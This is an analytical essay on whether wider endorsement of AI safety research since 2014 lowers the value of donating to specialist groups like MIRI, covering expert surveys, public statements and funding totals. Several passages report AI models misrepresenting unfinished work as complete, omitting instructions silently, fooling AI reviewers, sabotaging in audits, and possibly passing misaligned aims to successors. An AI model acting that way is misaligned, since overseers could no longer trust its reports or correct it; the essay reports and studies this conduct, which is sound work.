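In *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs*, Critch based his case for MIRI on its habit of asking how a proposed solution might break, rather than on any particular theory. He called this breaker-mode, an idea he borrowed from computer security. He thought nearly all the newcomers were in maker-mode and would work through the problems MIRI had identified by 2014, so nobody would notice any that MIRI had missed. His example of MIRI's method was a recent five-hour meeting in which he and three colleagues reviewed their priorities and asked which problems other approaches were likely to neglect. The meeting illustrates the method but doesn't establish that it works.

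Critch expected some newcomers to change within five years, and large companies now pay people to look for faults. Hubinger's team at Anthropic exists to stress-test alignment methods. Researchers also build "model organisms", AI models made to misbehave in a controlled setting, to study which safety methods work. An early 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a test of whether the company's pre-release audits could catch models trained to sabotage it. The audits caught a model that sabotaged overtly, which is presumably easier to catch than a subtle one. Critch's description of the newcomers may well have been fair in 2015, but it no longer fits all the largest developers.

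Outsiders can still find things that insiders miss. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (spring 2026) describes what happened when one researcher gave long, difficult tasks to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often skipped the harder parts and presented the work as finished. When the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often left out substantial parts without saying so. It typically admitted this at once when asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions.

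The researcher found this much worse than Anthropic's published reports on the models had suggested. The unusual tasks explained some of the gap. Anthropic might also have relied too heavily on its own metrics and in-house experience, and it might have had a commercial motive to understate the problem.

This is one user's impression, and the user was deliberately pushing the models to their limits. Anthropic had already reported a related fault, in which models take steps they shouldn't to finish a task. The researcher also thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. Still, this is the sort of fault Critch wanted people to look for, and somebody outside the company described it after the company had hired its own fault-finders. The outsider's advantage came from working on different tasks and having no product to defend, rather than from a special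 habit of mind, and it will probably last longer for that reason.

### Careers, products and funders

Soares and Critch argued that specialists were freer to choose their work. University researchers have to teach, publish and win grants, and companies need products. Soares said MIRI's staff would not switch problems to win a grant, or drop a problem when a three-year grant ran out. Critch feared that academics would relabel research they already planned. If many did, AI safety might come and go as a fad, and look afterwards like a way of turning alarm into grant money.

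Companies pay for safety research, but they also influence which research their staff attempt, and can narrow it without forbidding anything. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (late 2025), an anonymous former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications before publication. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and people who expected a refusal wondered why they should put in the time.

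Commercial pressure should fix some faults by itself. The Redwood researcher expected it to remove the ones that are easy to notice and measure, but was doubtful about tasks on which even human experts disagree. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave (2025), who founded the non-profit FAR.AI, urged safety researchers to work with this pressure by producing techniques so effective that they give developers who use them a competitive advantage. This would help with adoption, but it would also steer specialists towards work that companies already have a reason to do, and away from the unprofitable work that was supposed to justify having specialists.

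Non-profits also have to please their funders. According to Transformer, a small circle of donors connected with effective altruism pays for most of the specialist groups and many of the programmes that train their recruits. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, so the article does not come from a hostile outsider. One of its examples is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, joked in 2024 that students need advisers, funders need grant recipients, and there is free pizza. Critch made a similar criticism of universities in 2015, when he hoped that specialists would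 be different.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a harsher version of this charge in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He imagined two recruits. Alice spends months on a problem that he considers central, realises she is getting nowhere, and gives up. Bob picks something easier, produces results, and keeps his funding. Funders can see Bob's progress but can't easily tell whether it will help anyone survive. If this happens many times, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not those are the important ones.

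Wentworth took it as given that most current work was of little use and said he wasn't trying to persuade those who disagreed. A reviewer on the same forum replied that much of what he criticised was sensible, because people should prefer problems on which they can make progress. Even an organiser of the one conference he praised thought the blanket dismissal silly. Another reviewer, though, found his account of the incentives insightful. The story of Alice and Bob requires only that funders can measure output better than usefulness, which is true of most funders, so it doesn't depend on his low opinion of his colleagues.

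Eight of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* made a related complaint about insularity. Some wanted more contact with universities, others with social scientists or people who study present-day harms from AI. Ajeya Cotra thought that some specialists, including those at MIRI, had been too secretive, withholding results for fear of helping developers build more powerful systems. She took this secrecy as a bad sign about the quality of their work, since secret work gets little criticism and people with impressive results are usually tempted to share them.

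David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked specialists outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One common answer was that they were already working with everybody they wanted to talk to. Transformer also quotes a group of researchers who criticised studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They compared these studies with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which researchers read too much into their animals' behaviour. Most of the scheming papers were by a small, overlapping set of authors who all already expected powerful AI soon. The critics took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

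Specialists work this way partly because peer review in computer science is slow and often poor, and partly because it is quicker to hire or consult people they already know. Even the quickest conferences take about three months, which Marius Hobbhahn of the non-profit Apollo Research likened to three years in other fields. But insularity particularly weakens Critch's argument, because a group whose members all share the same assumptions is unlikely to be good at finding the flaws in its own ideas. An academic who thinks the whole subject overblown may be better at finding them than a close colleague.

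### Mistaking the easy part for the whole

A donor who gave MIRI $10,000 at the end of 2017 had a different worry about newcomers. The donor welcomed the AI safety test environments that DeepMind had published because they helped researchers see that there was a problem, but feared that those researchers would solve the problems in front of them and conclude that they had dealt with AI safety. The donor disclosed having friends at MIRI.

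If endorsement created a false sense that the work was complete, money and recruits would leave while the hardest part was still unsolved, and the next dollar spent on that part would be worth more than it seemed. The returns model leaves out this harm. In that model, newcomers can make specialist work less valuable by solving problems, but they can't make the remaining problems look smaller than they are.

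This argument is hard to test because specialists can respond to any success by saying that the real problem lies ahead. In 2022 Soares reviewed current research proposals to explain why he thought the hard part was neglected. He expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point suddenly become much more general, and that its good behaviour would not generalise as well. Good behaviour before that point is therefore little evidence against his view.

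By late 2025 specialists were among those saying that the problem was nearly solved. *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, by Garriga-Alonso, argues that AI systems are already starting to do what their users intend. In December he left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The following month David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

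Company researchers were among those who disagreed. In November 2025 Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he had first written for colleagues at Anthropic. He thought most current models were pretty well aligned but expected the problem to become much harder. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science there, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that many current methods rely on people being able to read and understand what a model does. Once they can't, he wrote, improving a model will feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team had spent much of 2025 on tasks with no clear right answer and had made little progress. These few cases don't show what most newcomers believe, and alignment researchers have an interest in saying that alignment needs more research. But they count against the assumption that only specialists will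 remember the hard part of the problem.

Garriga-Alonso's reply to Hubinger, in the discussion under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, was about marginal value. He thought Anthropic was doing a great job and should continue, "but the rest of us should go do something else", though he said things would be in terrible shape if everyone quit. Like Shah, he expected developers to learn from many small failures, and he thought each generation of models could help people supervise the next, which would be only slightly more capable. In his profile for MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, he still wants people to anticipate what later systems will be like and fix their problems in advance.

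Hubinger agreed that this was the main plan and that it might work. He feared that a misaligned model could ruin it without seizing power, if developers used that model to design its successor and it passed on its own aims instead of theirs. He also thought that the gap between one model and the next was growing, which would make supervision harder each time. As evidence, he cited exponential growth in the length of tasks that models could complete and in AI companies' revenue. Another participant objected that whether the gap is growing depends on the units chosen, since the logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line, and that combined benchmark scores had risen at a steady rate. None of these trends directly measures how hard it is for one model to supervise the next.

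The Redwood researcher's experience somewhat supports the 2017 donor's worry. The models seemed to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it, especially where the work was hard to check. They sometimes convinced AI reviewers that they had finished when they hadn't. Developers who rely on such models for safety research could wrongly conclude that they had solved a problem, and this could happen to specialists as easily as to newcomers.

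Even if Hubinger is right about the difficulty, a donor can't conclude that the next dollar should go to a specialist organisation. Hubinger and Leike already work on the hard part, inside a company with large models and plenty of money. To merit that dollar, an outside group has to offer an approach they are neglecting, or be better placed than they are to notice when their own approach has failed.

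## Surveys and public statements: how far the endorsement goes

Mainstream AI researchers are unlikely to take over the specialists' work unless they think it needs doing. AI Impacts, the group that interviewed Shah in 2019, has surveyed these researchers four times about the future of AI, including the chance that it leads to human extinction. Scientists and company staff have also signed public statements about the risk, and in September 2026 several of them gave their own estimates of it.

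### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, for the first survey, AI Impacts and its collaborators contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of them (21%) replied. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and the October 2023 survey had 2,778. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions hardly changed over these years, so the answers can reasonably be compared.

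AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the details. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10%) replied. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

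In one of its questions about extinction, AI Impacts asks respondents how likely it is that the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence" on humanity will be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives the median answer from 2022 as 5%. A separate team put a similar question to 296 conference presenters in 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2%.

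In 2023, 1,321 people answered a more direct question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. By December 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority give very large numbers. In the latest survey, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

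| Survey | Respondents | Outcome they assessed | Median chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (separate team) | 296 | Human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | High-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 (1,321 for this question) | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |

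The question changes halfway down the table, so the figures don't show a fivefold rise in concern since 2019. Even the doubling of the median between the last two rows overstates the change, since the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents in the middle change their minds. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at roughly 10% or higher, depending on how AI Impacts asked, according to a passage from the study quoted by IFLScience. In the latest survey, 51% put it at 10% or higher, with three versions of the question combined.

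In the latest survey, 72% of respondents also wanted more or much more AI safety research. This is the broadest mainstream endorsement specialist organisations have had, although respondents could have had very different kinds of research in mind.

### Wording and missing replies

Researchers' answers depend heavily on how AI Impacts phrases the question. In the latest survey, they gave high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, an even chance of arriving by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts was not sure why they were 56 years apart.

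The extinction estimates may be just as unstable. In 2023 the typical answer was still 5% when the question covered only the next hundred years. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger lay in that period, or paid little attention to the time limit. The direct question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the answers don't show how much of the 10% is for extinction alone.

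The missing replies are a bigger problem. About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted for the latest survey did not answer, so their views are unknown. If they were half as likely as the respondents to give a chance of at least 10%, the share giving that answer would be about 28% of everyone contacted, compared with 51% of respondents.

Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to answer. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the organisers asked their audience a version of the direct question. The average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the kind of people who attend such events, and partly to a change in the wording and the two years between the surveys.

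Researchers who answer an emailed invitation are presumably less unusual than people who attend an evening event about extinction. The 2023 team also checked for bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the traits the team could observe, but those did not include how worried the non-respondents were.

The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Company researchers were probably underrepresented in the latest survey, because AI Impacts drew its list from venues where the leading AI companies now publish less.

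Critics have been harsher. Scientific American headlined an article on the 2023 results *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, complained in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrated the method because of misunderstandings, and accepted that her group's terse account of the 2022 survey might be partly to blame. She has a point, since a survey of thousands of published researchers is much better evidence than a collection of quotations from famous ones. But it supports only the rough conclusion that a sizeable minority of AI researchers, and possibly half, think there is at least a one-in-ten chance of something as bad as extinction.

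### Other worries and outright dissent

AI researchers worry more about misinformation and manipulation than about extinction. In the latest survey, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said so of powerful AI systems with badly set goals, the danger most alignment research addresses. Some of the 72% who want more safety research may therefore want work on problems such as detecting fake videos. It is similarly unclear which kind of safety research the signatories of the 2015 letter wanted.

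Portfolio also describes a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern. Only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about biased hiring software. But an open question is probably a better guide to what people would choose to work on. A donor who hopes mainstream researchers will take over from specialists should give the 3% at least as much weight as the 72%.

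Researchers also disagree about what to do. When asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

A few prominent scientists reject the concern. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 0%, against about 50% for Hinton and Christiano and almost 100% for Yudkowsky. These numbers come from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and are only loosely comparable. In September 2026 Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. LeCun signed the 2015 letter, so a scientist could evidently sign it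 while seeing no risk of extinction.

Few AI researchers seem to dismiss the risk completely. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an online poll of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran in October 2026. Only 7.8% said it was not at all plausible that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, while 30.4% found it very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long term, and about half thought human-level AI would need a fundamental breakthrough. The poll was small and its sample may be unrepresentative, but the larger surveys also show optimism alongside concern.

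### Whether concern comes with knowledge

Some specialists suspect that mainstream researchers dismiss the risk because they have never studied the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking AI experts how concerned they were and how familiar they were with basic concepts in the safety literature. One basic idea in that literature, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark described in 2015, is that avoiding being switched off helps a system achieve almost any goal.

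Field found that many of the experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to core safety concepts. Those least familiar with the concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. One camp of experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

People who already worry about AI risk are more likely to read about it, and people who find the first few pages silly are likely to stop. Readers could therefore be more worried than non-readers even if the reading would not change a sceptic's mind. A better test would be to explain the concepts to a randomly chosen half of a group of sceptics and see whether they became more worried than the other half.

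If many AI experts still don't know the basic ideas, as Field's result suggests, organisations that teach those ideas still have plenty to do. The result also suggests that endorsement by the wider profession brings in fewer people who are ready for alignment research than the survey numbers imply. However, the most concerned researchers, who are presumably the most likely to move into safety, also know the most about it. A donor therefore shouldn't assume that newcomers don't understand the problem, although knowing what a term means is a long way from being able to do useful research on it.

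Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. This is a striking change from 2008 and 2009, when members of the AAAI panel were sceptical about an intelligence explosion. However, 25 interviewees are too few to represent the profession, and Krueger now runs a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI.

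The interviewees worried most often that power would become concentrated and that AI would speed up its own development out of public view. Seventeen of them expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, outside specialists may struggle to study the most important systems, even if many scientists agree that someone should study them.

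### What later signatories agreed to

The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement in May 2023. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* puts the number of signatories at over 350. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

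These signatories committed themselves to much more than the 2015 signatories did, because the new sentence is explicitly about extinction. But it includes no probability or specific request, so the heads of the AI companies could sign it and keep building more powerful systems, as they did.

The Future of Life Institute organised a more demanding statement in October 2025. Its signatories, again including Hinton and Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Anyone trying to build superintelligence would have found it awkward to sign and carry on as before. The statement is therefore better evidence of strong concern than the 2023 statement, but it is about policy and did not require signatories to do any research.

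More than 1,100 employees of AI laboratories had signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* when it appeared in July 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed it as companies. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* lists Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist at Meta AI, among the signatories. He warned that AI was progressing at a rate "that our society might not be ready for".

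Information Age described the signatories as begging the American government to slow AI down, but the passages it quotes are more cautious. The signatories said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress. They wanted those tools built but left open when to use them.

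Of the three texts, *Pacing the Frontier* has the clearest implications for the marginal value of specialist work, because its signatories publicly asked for tools that don't exist yet. An outside group that can supply some of them, such as a reliable way to check whether a company has really slowed down, now has potential users. This is a good reason to expect endorsement to make specialist work more valuable, but it applies only to work that bears on pacing. The companies that endorsed the letter could also build some of the tools themselves.

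Two specialist organisations, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, organised the 2023 and 2025 statements, so some of the mainstream endorsement that donors now see resulted from earlier donations. But a group that has already got Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the main AI companies to sign a sentence about extinction would gain little by getting them to sign a similar one.

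### The estimates of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

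Others gave higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records an estimate of about 50%, with no stated time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano, whom Bergal had counted among the relative optimists, now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

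These are serious people who know current systems unusually well, but the views of most of them are weak evidence of mainstream opinion. Hubinger, Irving and Christiano have all worked on alignment, and people who think AI is harmless rarely choose that career. Coxon's view is better evidence because he worked on ordinary AI development, specifically pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

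That month, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former AI laboratory staff. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade admitted the sample was unrepresentative. It had approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

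Coxon resigned and accused his employers of recklessness, which is hard to reconcile with what critics often suggest, that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. But his own account doesn't support his sweeping claim about "the people building AI". According to International Business Times, he also wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought staff at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

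### From agreement to work

If Coxon is right about Anthropic, people can fully accept the danger and still do the work that creates it, because they expect a competitor to do it otherwise. Academics have different reasons for carrying on. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes the same wariness of bold predictions that Soares had noticed in 2015. Its author attended an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave founded, where self-improving AI was a main topic. The author writes that it is now hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. Some expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

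This is one person's impression of colleagues, but it fits the surveys. When 72% of researchers say that AI safety should get more attention, they are mostly saying what somebody else should do. Ticking a box requires no sacrifice, and signing a statement that hundreds of eminent people have already signed requires very little. Changing fields can mean losing several years of publications. Nanda said he would leave his company if he did not believe his work there directly reduced the risks. For a donor, that is a better guide to what he will do next year than his 10%.

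Agreement still makes specialist work easier to staff and more likely to be useful. A doctoral student who wants to study alignment is less likely to meet a supervisor who finds the subject absurd, and a company whose staff have asked for tools to slow down is more likely to try one.

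## Funding records since 2014

Funding records are a better guide than signatures to how much work followed from endorsement, because a scientist can sign a statement about extinction without giving up any money, while a donor to alignment research gives up money that could have been spent on something else. The records are also relevant to a forum participant's objection to Soares in June 2015 that Musk's gift had made small donations to MIRI less valuable.

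### The 2015 grant round

Musk gave his $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which awarded about $7 million in grants that summer. According to MIRI, the grant money came from both Musk and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy says it contributed $1,186,000, so a little under $6 million of Musk's money went out in the first round. MIRI's main project won the fourth-largest grant, worth $83,000 a year for three years. Each year's payment equalled about 5% of MIRI's 2015 budget. That was too small a share of MIRI's costs to make small donations to MIRI less valuable, though Musk's gift may have reduced their value in other ways.

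Open Philanthropy liked the applications and hoped the institute would give it, as a potential funder, a say in choosing projects. The institute did, and Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first stage. Ten advanced, and four eventually won grants.

A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy's staff tried to work out what its contribution had changed. About eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the bar for funding before Open Philanthropy contributed. Some of those might have gone ahead anyway, because the institute could have cut other grants to make room. Six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well.

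The staff were less sure about the round as a whole. They considered 13 projects especially promising and thought nine of these would probably not have happened without the funding. Another eight grants went to effective altruists who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers who describe their existing plans as AI safety and then carry on as before. Critch had raised the same worry in 2015 without naming a case. Open Philanthropy didn't name one either, to avoid damaging anyone's reputation, but its staff had seen the applications and progress reports. The staff had low confidence in their judgements of individual projects. Still, a donor who counted the whole $7 million as new work on existential risk would have overestimated how much the field had grown.

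The grant round may also have attracted public money. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the 2015 open letter. Russell then persuaded the foundation to put similar language into one of its calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy could not tell whether the grant round contributed to this.

### Karnofsky's case in 2016

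In 2016 Holden Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that, within 20 years, someone would develop AI that changed the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He considered the problem highly neglected despite the open letter and the media attention.

He based this on who was doing the work and who was paying for it. AI research was a large field with plenty of corporate money, but little of it was about reducing risks, and the field's culture and institutions gave researchers little reason to change. Some private laboratories had expressed informal interest, and many strong academics had applied to the 2015 round. He still thought there was little dedicated technical work compared with the number of open questions.

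The field of funders looked no more crowded. Musk was now putting his time and a good deal of his money into OpenAI, then a non-profit. Government funders seemed to operate under heavy constraints, and other individual donors gave less or cared about different parts of the problem. Karnofsky had mainly doubted whether anyone could do useful work so early, but conversations about specific technical problems had largely changed his mind.

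His argument is persuasive about the problem but weaker as a case for the specialist organisations. He thought some of them could use much more money, but he also noted that few of their staff had much experience of mainstream AI research, and he wanted top AI researchers to take a leading role in thinking about the risks. Open Philanthropy's grants that year were consistent with this. It gave MIRI $500,000, while a new centre at the University of California, Berkeley, received $5.5 million, according to a participant in the discussion of MIRI's appeal that year. Endorsement had given donors respectable academics to support, so even if the problem was badly neglected, the next dollar should not necessarily go to the people who noticed it first.

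### Spending from 2014 to 2026

Nobody has counted the money in the same way for the whole period since 2014. Sebastian Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, counting money when recipients spent it rather than when donors announced it. Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, updated in January 2025, instead adds up grants from the main funders. McAleese sought to count research on the risks of advanced AI and left out work on issues such as privacy, fairness and jobs.

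More recent figures come from funders. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports its commitments for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (helping people and organisations enter the field). The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide for people seeking grants, lists what each large funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Many of its entries are best guesses based on public statements.

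| Year | Amount | Counted by | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | Farquhar | Spending on existential risk from AI, almost all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2015 | $3.3m | Farquhar | The same, with a rough guess for company researchers |
| 2016 | $6.6m | Farquhar | The same, at more than 50 organisations |
| 2017 | $10.5m | Farquhar | A forecast on the same basis |
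| 2017 to about 2024, in total | $336m | McAleese | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants only |
| 2022 (February to August) | $32m | McAleese | FTX Future Fund only |
| 2023 | About $80m | McAleese | The sum of three funders: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2024 | $111m | McAleese | Grants from all the main funders, including $10m from the National Science Foundation and $9.9m from OpenAI |
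| 2024 | $168m | Coefficient Giving | Its own commitments only |
| 2025 | $351m | Coefficient Giving | Its own commitments only |
| 2025 | About $550m | *AI safety funder bulletin* | The sum of its entries for each funder |
| 2026 | Over $1bn | Coefficient Giving | Its own commitments only, projected for the full year |
| 2026 | About $1.8bn | *AI safety funder bulletin* | The sum of its entries for expected giving |

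The two rows for 2024 are hard to reconcile. McAleese's $111 million includes $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, but Coefficient Giving, as that funder is now called, reports commitments of $168 million. McAleese worked from a public database of grants, so he would have missed any that Open Philanthropy didn't publish. Coefficient Giving also uses broader categories and may count several years of a grant at once. By its own figures, its commitments roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. A donor who compared McAleese's total for 2024 with the bulletin's for 2025 would instead conclude that the field had grown about fivefold.

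Funding has grown by more than differences in definition can explain. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than McAleese's total for all funders in 2024. Coefficient Giving also committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Specialist organisations have therefore received a good deal of the new money.

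The amount of work has presumably grown much less than the spending. Farquhar pointed out that when a researcher moved from a frugal non-profit to OpenAI, as several did in 2016, their recorded cost could rise about tenfold. He allowed that a researcher might be ten times as valuable at a big laboratory, but spending figures can't show whether that is true. Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries to compete for staff, and some of the 2026 money will go towards paying the same people more for the same work.

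The bulletin's total for 2026 is also only partly about existential risk. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and made no grants of this kind in 2025. The foundation's programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of AI models. But the bulletin leaves out government schemes such as the Alignment Project, through which Britain's AI Security Institute funds alignment research.

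Donors probably expect to give more in 2026 than in all earlier years combined. If all the work they fund can substitute for specialists' work, then under the logarithmic rule the next dollar will do less than half as much good at the end of the year as at the beginning. The rule may not fit, and much of the work won't be a substitute, but a donor who learned about the field in 2016 can no longer rely on Karnofsky's description of it.

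Coefficient Giving's account is mixed on whether more money would help. It says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its main constraint is its own staff's time. Karnofsky said much the same about senior staff time in 2016, when the sums were tiny. If people are the bottleneck, extra money won't quickly produce extra research. But Coefficient Giving also expects to turn down good proposals so it can concentrate on its most important bets, and another donor could fund the proposals it rejects.

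Mainstream endorsement and the growth in funding both came after 2014, but this timing does not show that endorsement caused the growth. Coefficient Giving says it expanded recently because many experts now expect powerful AI sooner, and because its own staff have been impressed by the progress of AI systems, their experience of using them and AI companies' revenue. It also wants the field to be ready for new donors. Changes in expert opinion are among these reasons, but the technology and the companies' revenue seem to matter more. Individual fortunes have also had large effects, which changes in scientific opinion do not explain. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects within seven months in 2022, then closed that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

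### What companies and universities spend

Farquhar's totals include company researchers, each of whom he guessed cost $300,000 a year in salary, computing and overheads. He estimated the time they spent on safety by talking to some of them and to people elsewhere. Google DeepMind, which he thought had the largest company team, had three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016. At his guessed rate, that team would have cost about $1 million a year.

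McAleese estimated company spending separately. He took the size of the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company called Conjecture, multiplied it by an average salary, and doubled the result to cover other costs. This came to $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He chose to double salaries after looking at the tax returns of two non-profits, MIRI and Redwood Research, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. He thought the estimate was probably too low because companies spend much more on computing.

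Neither estimate draws on a safety budget published by a company, so outsiders have to infer spending from headcounts. Even a published budget would need careful interpretation, because a method that makes a model follow instructions also makes it easier to sell. Company researchers are the newcomers most likely to do the same work as specialists, but nobody outside the companies can say whether spending on that research is now a tenth of what donors give or several times as much. This makes it much harder to judge the value of giving a specialist organisation another dollar.

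University spending is no clearer. McAleese cites a rough calculation that academics contribute about as much to AI safety as effective altruists do. It starts with the large amount of academic work on topics such as transparency and reliability, then discounts it heavily because most of it is only loosely related to the risks of advanced AI. The result depends almost entirely on the discount, which is an estimate of how much the academic work overlaps with work on those risks.

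### Why MIRI's donors held back in 2016

MIRI's fundraisers brought in $597,000 in 2014 and $955,000 in 2015, the year of the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter on AI. This growth is evidence against the idea that Musk's gift immediately made small donors lose interest.

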